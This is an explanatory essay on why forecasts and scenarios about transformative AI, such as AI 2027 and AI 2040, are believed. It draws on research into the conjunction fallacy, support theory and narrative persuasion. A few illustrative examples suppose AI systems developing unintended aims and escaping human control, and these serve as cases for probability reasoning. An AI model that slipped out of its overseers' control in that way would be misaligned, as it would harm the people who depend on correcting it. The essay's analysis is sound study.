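# How scenarios and forecasts about transformative AI come to be believed and acted upon

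## Forecasts, scenarios and frames, and the steps from hearing one to acting on it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more. Nobody has observed AI cause such a change, so the legislators, officials, funders, executives and investors who make decisions about it work from dated forecasts, written scenarios, expert surveys and charts that extrapolate trends. Which of these sources people believe, and what makes them act on that belief, are questions about the audience as much as about AI, and one can study them without first deciding whose forecast is right.

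### The terms

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that was about to make AI risk a major priority. He gave three ways AI could qualify. It might do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that brings on a transition as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It might do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, at about the cost of employing people. Or a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might itself bring on such a transition. AI could meet any of these criteria while lacking many human abilities, so the term is broader than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence,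 an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field.

A forecast is a claim that a stated event will happen by a stated time, with a probability given or implied. For example, Karnofsky's post put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. A timeline is a person's or group's estimate of when a given AI capability will arrive. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) estimated that 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later.

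A scenario is a connected account of one way the future could go, offered as possible but not necessarily likely. In "Plateau", one of the scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, which was written for policymakers, AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. Most scenarios are also narratives, meaning that they present actors, events and causes in sequence rather than listing facts or arguments. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds the world's largest datacentres while its rivals trail by three to nine months. A chart of rising computing power could show the same trend without a narrative.

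A frame is the choice of which aspect of an issue to put first, such as competition, danger or jobs. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and presented its arrival largely as a race between the United States and China. Another writer could make the same forecast from the same trend lines but frame it around unemployment.

### Why outcomes are a weak test

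People usually judge a forecaster by comparing her forecasts with what happened. This works well for weather forecasters, who issue hundreds of forecasts a year and learn the result of each within days, but people forecasting transformative AI have almost none of these advantages.

In May 2016, Karnofsky forecast a chance of "at least 10%" that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. Suppose someone else had said 50 per cent, and treat his figure as exactly 10. If transformative AI has arrived by 2036, the outcome favours the 50 per cent forecast by five to one (0.5 against 0.1). If it has not, the outcome favours the 10 per cent forecast by only 1.8 to one (0.9 against 0.5), which is weak evidence after twenty years. The words "at least" make his forecast even harder to fault, since someone who believes 50 per cent can agree with it. Repetition normally makes up for the weakness of single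 results, but Karnofsky counted only two transitions of the relevant size in roughly 10,000 years.

People may also watch the same decade and disagree about whether the event took place. Karnofsky conceded that even his detailed definition was far from precise. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone tried to reduce the ambiguity by separating three levels of transformative AI. They reserved the highest, "radically transformative", for change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. They defined the levels by a technology's potential because nobody can be certain in advance how much social change a given kind of AI will bring, but there is no obvious date on which to score a forecast about potential.

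A performative forecast changes the outcome it describes because people act on it. In an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, said he worried that AI companies would use the scenario in pitches to investors and cite it to excuse cutting corners on safety. He doubted that this made much difference, because the companies would find another justification without it, and he hoped that if more people thought about the dangers, they would steer away from them. If they do, the catastrophe in the forecast won't happen, and no one will be able to tell from the historical record alone whether the forecast was mistaken or the warning worked.

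Scenarios are also hard to check against events. Kokotajlo told Sun that the probability of events happening exactly as *AI 2027* describes is extremely small, because every added claim lowers it. Reality was therefore always going to diverge from the text. It is more useful to ask whether events broadly resemble the scenario, and friendly and hostile readers will disagree about that.

The near-term parts of a scenario are easier to check. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is an earlier scenario covering 2022 to 2026. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, reviewed it in *Introducing AI 2027* and judged it very largely right. Its misses included two events that happened earlier than it predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI first beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025. Alexander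 is not a neutral judge of his co-author's work, but these dates are easy to confirm. More importantly, a good record on export controls and board games is weak evidence about the later parts of *AI 2027*, which are set after machines surpass people at AI research.

In the introduction to *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo wrote that he fully expected the world to diverge quickly from his account, and he asked critics who held this against him to produce their own scenario from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. The demand is fair in principle, but there is almost nobody to compare him with. When his group later held a contest for AI scenarios, it drew about 15 entries, most of which he thought very poor.

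### From attention to action

People who have to decide this year cannot wait for the outcome, so they accept or reject a forecast or scenario on other grounds. Someone who acts on one has noticed it, understood it, found it plausible, given it a probability and endorsed it, usually in that order. Each step can fail separately.

According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, millions of people read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance. Kokotajlo told Sun that some readers took the scenario as a statement of what will happen, when the authors meant it as a best guess among many branches. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, not their median. The difference matters because someone who gives 2027 a 15 per cent chance and every later year a little less can call 2027 the most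 likely year while thinking it 85 per cent likely that AGI comes in some other year or never.

A reader who finds a scenario plausible thinks that it is coherent and that the people in it behave believably. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, an early text on the method, gives two conditions: the scenario must start from some reasonable version of the present, and its characters must act as readers expect decision-makers to act. Kokotajlo applied similar standards when he marked the entries to his contest. One entry lost points because the Pope gives a speech and the world moves on to global governance. Plausibility in this sense is a qualitative judgement, and it can mislead in both directions. The Hudson text warns that history will produce sequences of events that most observers would have found implausible beforehand. A reader can also find a scenario entirely plausible and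 still give it a judged probability (the probability a person states for an event, whether or not it obeys the rules of probability) of one per cent.

Endorsement means publicly backing a statement, and a person can endorse a forecast without agreeing with its date. A recommendation from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio appears at the top of *AI 2027*. He urged people to read the scenario because such work can draw attention to important questions, and added that nobody has a crystal ball.

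Finally, people can act on a forecast without believing that the event is likely. Karnofsky wrote in his post that the only defensible position on when transformative AI would arrive was very high uncertainty, and that he was highly confident only of a probability of at least 1 per cent within 20 years. His organisation still made AI risk a major priority. He said the 10 per cent figure affected how highly the cause ranked, but that it would probably have remained a focus area without that figure.

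Karnofsky's reasoning can be written as a formula, although he did not write it as one. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that otherwise occurs with probability *p*. The precaution is worth its cost on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the loss is a hundred times the cost, any probability above 1 per cent is enough. Someone can think the event will probably not happen and still prepare for it, as most people who insure a house against fire do. The formula assumes that the precaution works and that somebody can roughly estimate the loss. With AI, both assumptions are open to dispute, so two people who assign the same probability can reach opposite decisions.

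People skip steps in other ways too. The investor pitches that worry Kokotajlo would be using a scenario without believing it. He also claims that a great many employees of AI companies expect something more or less like *AI 2027* but are too busy bringing it about to write about it. If he is right (he bases this on people he knows, not a survey), they hold the belief without drawing the conclusion he hoped for. The sequence helps locate where a statement gained or lost influence.

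### From RAND to "AI 2040"

*Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) traces scenario writing as a planning method to Herman Kahn and his associates in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Kahn wrote out hypothetical sequences of events that led to nuclear war with the Soviet Union, to show planners that different sequences could end very differently. He insisted that these were possibilities, not forecasts, and gave them no probabilities.

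Kahn founded the Hudson Institute in the 1960s, and corporate planners came to him. The oil company Shell drew on the institute's expertise for its first long-term studies in 1967, as Polytechnique Insights' *Case study* recounts. Two Shell planners, Ted Newland and Henk Alkema, sent the first oil-price scenarios to senior executives by mid-1971, according to Harvard Business Review (2013). Pierre Wack, who joined the work around the same time, made the method famous and changed what "scenario" meant. Kahn's scenarios were paths from the present, whereas Wack's team at Shell, like Ian Wilson's at General Electric, described alternative future states and cared less about the steps that led there. The later AI scenarios are closer to Kahn's because they describe dated events.

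Wilson's team attached probabilities to its four futures for the American consumer market. Wack refused to use probabilities, and his view prevailed among scenario planners for decades. His followers argued that a probability makes a scenario look like a prediction, and that managers then plan only for the likeliest one, even though an unlikely scenario may hold the greatest threat or opportunity. They preferred to treat all the scenarios as equally likely and prepare for each. Millett objects that nobody does treat them equally. In his experience of more than 100 projects, planners and executives drift towards the scenario they find most interesting, which tends to be the one that suits the company's culture and wishes, and having to state a probability forces them to explain themselves. Millett has an interest in this conclusion, since he spent much of his career developing and selling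 a method that used probabilities. Still, his objection matters for how scenarios influence people, because readers form their own sense of how likely a scenario is even when they are given no probability.

Shell today describes its scenarios as "absolutely not predictions" and also denies that they state what should happen. The historian Jenny Andersson challenges this account in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a study based on the scenario archives. She argues that Shell used scenarios to counter claims by oil-producing states and environmentalists that oil was a limited resource, and to project a future in which innovation overcame such limits. The first scenarios also went to policymakers in Britain and the United States, to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the producers' cartel. If she is right, a document can be used to persuade even when its authors say it is neither a prediction nor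 advice.

The AI scenarios developed largely outside this corporate tradition, and most of them give dates. The latest, *AI 2040*, comes from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded.

| Document | Date | Form | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, "What 2026 Looks Like" | 6 August 2021 | Year-by-year future history, published as a blog post | To be as realistic as the author could manage, and to learn from the attempt |
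| Aschenbrenner, "Situational Awareness" | June 2024 | Series of essays, 165 pages, arguing from trend lines | To tell readers what a few hundred insiders see coming |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, "AI 2027" | 3 April 2025 | Dated narrative with two endings and research supplements | Predictive accuracy |
| AI Futures Project, "AI 2040: Plan A" | July 2026 | Dated narrative with policy supplements | To recommend a course of action and test it for weaknesses |

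*AI 2027* states that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation", and the way it was written mostly fits that aim. The team wrote one period, then the next, until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing sessions in which participants act as governments or companies) and comments from over 100 people. Kokotajlo had explained the reason for this method in 2021, saying that most authors begin with an ending and arrange the story to reach it, while reality runs forwards. The ending in which humanity slows down is a partial exception, because the team wrote it afterwards to show a more hopeful way things could go.

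*AI 2040* starts from a goal, which the Hudson Institute's older *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* calls the normative approach. The analyst picks a future worth reaching or avoiding and asks what events might lead to it, accepting a relatively implausible story if necessary. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. *AI 2040* describes the adoption of its plan as a recommendation that is not expected to happen, and only the effects that follow from it as predictions. It also gives 2030 as the year when AI research in the scenario would have become fully automated without the deal. If governments adopt the plan, nobody will be able to check that date, and if they ignore it, nobody will be able to check the predicted effects.

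## Why a detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is

Kokotajlo's remark that every added claim lowers the probability of *AI 2027* follows from the conjunction rule, one of the simplest laws of probability. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Whenever A and B both happen, A happens, so the combination can't be more probable than A alone, whether or not the events are related. For example, superintelligence is at least as likely to arrive in 2040 as it is to arrive in 2040 after the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. But the agreement gives a reason for the late date, so someone who reads about both may find 2040 easier to believe than someone who sees only the date. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a combination of events more probable than one of its parts.

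### The forecasters in Istanbul

The best-known test of this with forecasts is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In July 1982 they recruited 115 people at an international congress on forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. Everyone answered on the same nine-point scale, from less than 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent or more.

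Forecasters asked only about the break in relations gave it an average probability of 0.14 per cent. Those asked about the break together with the invasion gave an average of 0.47 per cent, more than three times as much. Both averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few high answers. In a second pair of questions, the gap was smaller but in the same direction. The average was 0.22 per cent for a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36 per cent for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

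Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that an invasion of Poland is a plausible cause of the break. People find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, and a high estimate of the first raises their estimate of the second. Of the students asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58 per cent thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the researchers removed the causal link by asking whether the first man had had a heart attack and a second, unrelated man was over 55, only 29 per cent made the error, although neither the age nor the illness had become any rarer.

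Some causes make a scenario seem more likely than others do. In another experiment, students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman by likelihood. They ranked "killed one of his employees" higher when the statement added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to the reader unprompted. They suspected that the oil question produced a smaller gap because anyone who imagines a collapse in oil consumption already thinks of high prices. If the same holds for AI scenarios, mentioning that companies want profits makes a scenario seem only slightly more likely. An unfamiliar but sensible explanation of, say, why a company would let an AI system it distrusts run its research has a larger effect.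 This is an extrapolation, since the experiments used descriptions of a sentence or two, not long narratives.

No forecaster in Istanbul contradicted himself, because each saw only one version. The same is true of most people who read a scenario, who also rarely have the bare outcome next to it for comparison. But as a commenter observed on *Conjunction fallacy*, a page of the online forum LessWrong, an inconsistency between two estimates doesn't show which of them is wrong. The added detail may have misled the second group, or the first group may have answered too low because it didn't think of Poland. The second possibility is a serious one for AI, since someone who has never thought about how an AI catastrophe could happen may give a low figure mainly because nothing comes to mind.

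Other psychologists doubted that people in these experiments were reasoning badly. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argued that many participants take "probable" to mean something closer to "plausible" or "credible", and that their answers make sense on that reading. Tversky and Kahneman had already tried to rule this out with a bet that didn't use the word. They asked 260 students to bet on one of three colour sequences appearing in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, for a prize of $25. One sequence was the same as another but with an extra green at the front, so it could win only if the shorter one did too. But the longer sequence looked more typical of a mostly green die, and 65 per cent of the students who played for real money chose it.

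People make fewer mistakes when a question leads them to count cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks. The second group is part of the first, so it can't be larger, but 65 per cent of students gave it the higher figure. That fell to 31 per cent when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25 per cent when the question asked "how many of the 100 participants", and to 11 per cent with both changes. Nobody can count real futures for AI, but a reader can still imagine a hundred of them and estimate how many include the outcome, and how many of those reach it by the route in the story.

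### Support theory

A writer can also make an event seem more likely without adding any new claim, by describing its separate parts or the different ways it could happen. Psychologists call this unpacking. Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to explain it, and *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) sets out and extends the theory.

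The theory assumes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description A has a support, s(A), which is the strength of evidence that the person feels there is for it. The feeling may rest on data, or only on how easily examples come to mind. If exactly one of A and B must be true, the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

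The theory also assumes that splitting a description into its parts raises its support or leaves it unchanged. "Homicide" gets no more support than "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger", and usually less, although the two phrases cover the same deaths. Naming the parts may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or draw more attention to ones they knew about.

Suppose a person gives "no AI catastrophe" a support of 9 and "AI catastrophe" a support of 1 (the numbers are invented). A writer then describes three routes to catastrophe: an accident in AI-run infrastructure, deliberate misuse by a state, and an AI system that escapes human control. The person gives each route on its own a support of 0.6. Later, the person reads an equally concrete account of how things could go well.

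| What the person has in mind | Support for catastrophe | Support for no catastrophe | Judged probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bare labels | 1 | 9 | 1 / 10 = 10% |
| Three routes to catastrophe, and a bare "no catastrophe" | 1.8 | 9 | 1.8 / 10.8 = 16.7% |
| Three routes to catastrophe, and several ways things go well | 1.8 | 14 | 1.8 / 15.8 = 11.4% |

The person may have learned nothing new about AI between these judgments. The 1.8 assumes that the three supports add up in full, which is the most the theory allows, so the second judgment could fall anywhere from 10 to 16.7 per cent. The theory describes how people judge and doesn't establish which of the three answers is best. Moving from 10 to 16.7 per cent may be an improvement if the person had forgotten that states might misuse AI, but if she had already allowed for it, the increase comes only from the wording. A writer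 who wants to reassure can do the same by listing the ways things go well and leaving "catastrophe" as a single word.

Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on 115 Stanford students and staff. Participants read that a student had taken a certain course and was definitely majoring in one of four subjects: economics, political science, psychology or sociology. They then judged the probability of each major in separate questions. The four probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, but 108 of the 115 participants gave answers that totalled more. Koehler and colleagues cite the same pattern in judgments by physicians and options traders.

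On this account, this happens because people who consider economics treat "not economics" as a single lump and give it less support than they would give the three other subjects if each were named. If all four majors deserve equal support but people count the lump at half its proper weight, as 1.5 instead of 3, each major gets 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40 per cent, and the total is 160 per cent.

The 1997 paper added to the theory that this neglect grows with the evidence for the possibility being judged. Totals were higher when the course was typical of social science students, such as statistics, than when it was one such as modern physics. Someone who sees strong evidence for psychology has less reason to go through the alternatives one by one, even when the evidence fits them equally well. People could easily make the same mistake about AI. A surge in spending on datacentres fits a sudden leap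 to superintelligence, a slow boom and a financial bubble. Someone who reads about the surge in a story about the leap may count it as evidence for the leap without asking how well it fits the other two.

### Imagining and explaining

Experts are also susceptible to unpacking, even about events whose outcome they know. In experiments reported in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked foreign-policy specialists to judge how likely peaceful and more violent endings to the Cuban missile crisis had been as the days went by in October 1962. Some of the specialists first divided the violent endings into kinds, such as fighting that stayed in the Caribbean or spread beyond it, and conventional or nuclear war. They gave violent endings higher probabilities than the others did, and thought those endings had stayed possible for longer. The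 effect was largest among experts with an open style of thinking, which is associated with better forecasts in Tetlock's other research. Their willingness to consider how history could have gone differently also led them to give incompatible endings probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent.

Just imagining an event can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and colleagues (1977) asked people to read a patient's case history and explain why he might later have done a particular thing, such as killing himself or running for political office. Afterwards they thought that event more likely, even if they had known from the start that the event was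 hypothetical.

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In an experiment by Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1985), people who imagined catching a disease with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, people who tried to imagine the disease thought they were less likely to catch it than people who only read the description.

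Both effects matter for AI, whether or not a story involves readers emotionally. *AI 2027* gives readers a ready-made picture and explanation of events, which may be enough to raise their estimates of how likely those events are. Someone who has only heard that AI might cause human extinction may lower their estimate for an equally bad reason, because they tried and failed to picture how software could do that. The difficulty of imagining an event depends on a person's knowledge and imagination, and is little evidence of how likely the event is.

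### Six steps at 80 per cent

The longer a scenario is, the more its probability depends on the number of steps. Suppose a story about AI contains six developments:

1. AI systems take over most programming.
2. They take over most AI research.
3. The resulting systems surpass people in almost every field.
4. Their developer puts them to use despite warnings.
5. The systems turn out to have aims that nobody intended.
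6. People fail to regain control of them.

Suppose a scenario depends on six developments, each 80 per cent likely given that all the earlier ones have happened. The probability that all six happen is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. A reader who finds each step likely may still feel roughly 80 per cent sure of the whole scenario. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* examines this tendency to overestimate the probability of several things happening together, and reports that memory aids improve people's estimates. Writing down the six probabilities before judging the whole scenario is a simple aid of that kind.

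Tversky and Kahneman also pointed out that judging by scenarios favours an outcome that comes about through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. This doesn't systematically favour either pessimists or optimists about AI. If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong in sequence, a story in which they all do will make it look too likely, and the same is true of safety if it requires six precautions to work. Readers of *AI 2040* are as exposed to this error as readers of *AI 2027*. People who disagree about AI risk often disagree about whether catastrophe or safety is the outcome that requires a series of steps to all happen. Multiplying the steps' probabilities can't settle this, because the calculation is the same in both cases.

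In *Burdensome Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued from the Istanbul experiment that readers should recoil at the word "and" in a prediction and treat every added detail as making it less likely. He suggested measuring the reduction in bits, where each bit halves the probability. A claim with a probability of one half counts as one bit and a claim with a probability of one sixteenth counts as four, so a story that needs both comes to five bits, or a probability of one in 32. Even likely steps add up. A step with a probability of 80 per cent is only about a third of a bit, but six of them come to nearly two. Yudkowsky also imagined a futurist describing a war fought with nanotechnology that begins when China rejects an arms-control agreement, and asked how the futurist could know that it would be China. One can ask the same about the countries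 and companies in an AI scenario. Leaving them unnamed would make the scenario more probable, but less useful to an official who has to plan for something in particular.

### When multiplying gives too low a figure

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay replied that people who write detailed scenarios usually mean that something like the scenario will happen, not exactly what they describe. *Frankenstein* had practically no chance of coming true as written, but it conveys the danger of reckless experiments more vividly than a general warning does. The commenter admitted that some readers would mistake the invented details for the claim itself, which Kokotajlo says happened with *AI 2027*.

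A scenario can be defended as one example from a family of storylines with the same ending. If the published storyline and 20 others each have a 1 per cent chance, and no two of them can both happen, together they give the ending a 21 per cent chance. The ending can therefore be much more likely than the published storyline. But this defence works only if the author says which storylines belong to the family. If a slower timetable, a different country and a milder ending all count as "something like this", almost nothing could show that the scenario was wrong.

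Another reply is that the steps in a scenario may depend on one another. In the six-step chain, each 80 per cent was conditional on the earlier steps, so multiplying them gives the exact probability of the whole chain. But people often multiply the probabilities that each development seems to have today, taken alone. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that AI research is easy to automate, in which case each of the six developments is 98 per cent likely, and a 25 per cent chance that it is hard, in which case each is 26 per cent likely. Each development, taken alone, then has a probability of 80 per cent. Because the six tend to happen together or not at all, the probability of the whole chain is about 66 per cent, while multiplying the six separate probabilities would give only 26 per cent.

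Yudkowsky, who had warned against details, later described the opposite error, which he named the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who wants to estimate the probability of an event breaks it into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a very small number that looks careful. According to Yudkowsky, the estimate comes out too low because people don't properly update on the earlier stages having happened, hesitate to call any stage nearly certain, and leave out other routes to the same result. The hesitation alone can lower the estimate a lot. If each of six stages really has a probability of 95 per cent and a cautious forecaster writes 80, he gets 26 per cent instead of 74.

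His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall. Trump won, but that alone doesn't refute the forecast, because events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen. The method's weakness was visible beforehand: a candidate who has survived five stages has proved much stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the sixth should be well above one half.

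The number of stages is also partly the forecaster's choice. Adding a seventh step at 80 per cent to the AI chain lowers the total to 21 per cent. A sceptic can keep lowering the estimate by adding steps, and an alarmist can keep raising it by adding routes to catastrophe. People can also use the label "multiple-stage fallacy" to dismiss any multiplication whose result they dislike. A fairer check is to estimate each stage again assuming the earlier ones have happened, add the probabilities of other routes to the same ending, and compare the result with a direct estimate of that ending. If one method gives 26 per cent and the other 70, at least one of them is wrong, but as with the two groups in Istanbul, the gap doesn't show which.

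### Whether a second scenario helps

Scenario planners have long recommended writing several scenarios, partly to stop people from fixating on one. This should work according to support theory, because a second scenario with a different ending spells out alternatives to the first, as in the last row of the table above. Experimental results are mixed, and most experiments measured people's confidence in their own forecasts, not the probability they gave to a scenario.

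Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) reported two experiments on confidence and two on the consistency of people's beliefs. He concluded that scenarios help because the conjunction fallacy makes unusual futures believable, which counteracts people's overconfidence in their usual expectations. The business students who took part widened the ranges around their forecasts of things like profit margins and market share after working with scenarios. But there was no control group, as Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues point out in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014). The students might therefore have widened their ranges because they had thought about the question for longer.

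Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, did use a control group and found the opposite. Psychology undergraduates who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than the control group in their fifty-year forecasts of matters such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago.

Phadnis and colleagues studied experts advising American transport agencies on real investments. Each expert worked through one scenario and then saw how the investments fared in the others. At an ocean port, 69.5 per cent of the experts' judgments changed between the start and the end, but their average confidence barely changed, from 0.811 to 0.814. After working with a single scenario, experts became more favourable to the investments that were useful in it and less favourable to the rest. The researchers had not asked them how likely that scenario was. This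 study had no control group either, because the agencies needed everyone's advice.

Seeing a second, opposite scenario can even make the first one more influential. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* compared people who saw one scenario with people who also saw its opposite. Those who saw both made more extreme forecasts in the direction of the original scenario and were more confident in them. An optimistic scenario apparently looks more optimistic beside a gloomy one. This doesn't contradict support theory, because the participants were judging what would follow from a scenario, not whether it would come true. Still, a reader who gets a reassuring AI scenario alongside a frightening one may come away with a more extreme idea of what each would involve.

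Calling a scenario "plausible" rather than "probable" seems to offer little protection against overestimating its likelihood. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025), Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions given to 264 participants, all with at least a first degree. Participants studied diagrams of the causes behind British house prices and deaths from COVID-19, then gave a high and a low value for a date some months ahead. Some were asked for "probable" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones. For house prices, the average gap between high and low was about £66,000 to £85,000 for "probable" values, depending on the diagram, £83,000 to £100,000 for "plausible" ones and £174,000 to £213,000 for "surprising" ones. For deaths, the "probable" and "plausible" ranges did not differ significantly, and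 a follow-up questionnaire showed that people understood the two words in much the same way. Diagrams with more causes and more links between them made no significant difference to the ranges.

The participants were not professional planners, and they estimated quantities rather than judging stories. Still, the result is a problem for authors who call a scenario plausible and expect readers not to take that to mean probable. Asking readers what would surprise them seems to make them consider a wider range of possibilities.

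## How stories compare with expert information

The scenarios that the forecasters judged in Istanbul were only a sentence or two long, too short to become absorbed in. A reader who spends an hour with a long narrative may also be influenced by what psychologists call narrative transportation, which means being so absorbed in a story that it takes up the reader's attention, mental images and feelings.

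### Narrative transportation

Green and Brock (2000) set out and tested the theory in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. They borrowed the psychologist Richard Gerrig's comparison of a reader to a traveller. A reader who enters a story's world loses touch with parts of her own, including facts that contradict the story, and returns somewhat changed.

An absorbed reader also argues back less. Green and Brock drew on Daniel Gilbert's work, which suggests that people believe what they read by default and have to make an effort to disbelieve it. Someone who wants to know what happens next is unlikely to stop and make that effort. A story can also feel like first-hand experience, which strongly shapes attitudes. Readers may grow attached to a character and give more weight to that character's beliefs. Arguments persuade differently, because someone who follows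 an argument closely compares it with her own opinions and knowledge.

In the early experiments, participants read "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping centre. They then rated how absorbed they had been, including how easily they could picture the events and whether their minds had wandered. More absorbed readers agreed more with the beliefs that the story implied, and in a second experiment the most absorbed readers found fewer false notes in the text. On its own this is weak evidence that absorption changes beliefs, because people who already agree with a story may become absorbed in it more easily. The fourth experiment, with 258 participants, is more convincing because Green and Brock used reading instructions to make some people less absorbed, and those people then held the beliefs implied by the story less strongly.

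Stories generally had the same effect whether the researchers labelled them as fact or as fiction. If that carries over to AI scenarios, a note explaining that a scenario is not a prediction may do little to weaken its effect on an absorbed reader. But a scenario with dates and research supplements is very different from a murder story, and some readers of *AI 2027* were presumably checking its assumptions rather than following its characters. The effect also may not last. Green and Appel (2024), in a recent restatement of the theory, say only that a story changes people "at least temporarily".

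### Stories against no story, and against statistics

Many researchers have measured how much stories change people's minds, and several have averaged the findings of many studies in meta-analyses. The effect they find depends heavily on what they compare the story with.

The easier test compares people who got a story with people who got nothing or something unrelated. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that fit it, and 0.19 for attitudes. They had only five studies of behaviour. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* reports a much smaller average, 0.063, from 25 studies of health messages. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, pooled experiments with films, television, radio and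 podcasts.

However, a story about cancer screening also contains facts about it, so these comparisons don't show that the storytelling made the difference. To test that, researchers have to give the other group similar information in another form. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 such comparisons. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Effectiveness of Narrative vs. Statistical Evidence* (Xu, 2022) pooled 50 studies with about 13,000 participants.

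The table converts all results to standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers differ. An effect of 0.24 standard deviations means that about 59 in 100 people who got the story score above the other group's average, compared with 50 if the story had no effect.

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard | Story against no story, effect on beliefs | about 0.35 |
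| *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* | Effect of health stories | about 0.13 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Film, television or radio story against no message or an unrelated one | 0.24 (0.14 to 0.33) |
| Rahmani and colleagues | The same kinds of story against a non-narrative message with equivalent content | 0.23 (−0.13 to 0.60) |
| Xu | Narrative against statistical evidence | about 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) |

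The figures in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals. The estimate in the fourth row favours stories, but its interval ranges from a large advantage to a small disadvantage. Xu's interval is much narrower and close to zero. The two meta-analyses cover different kinds of message, but neither establishes that a story persuades better than the same case made without one.

Two further results give reason for caution about AI scenarios, which most people read as long texts on a screen, with other things to do. In Rahmani and colleagues' data, stories had an average effect of 0.32 in laboratories, where participants have little choice but to watch, and 0.11 in field experiments, where the interval included zero. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* found that audio and video stories had a significant effect on health outcomes, but printed ones did not.

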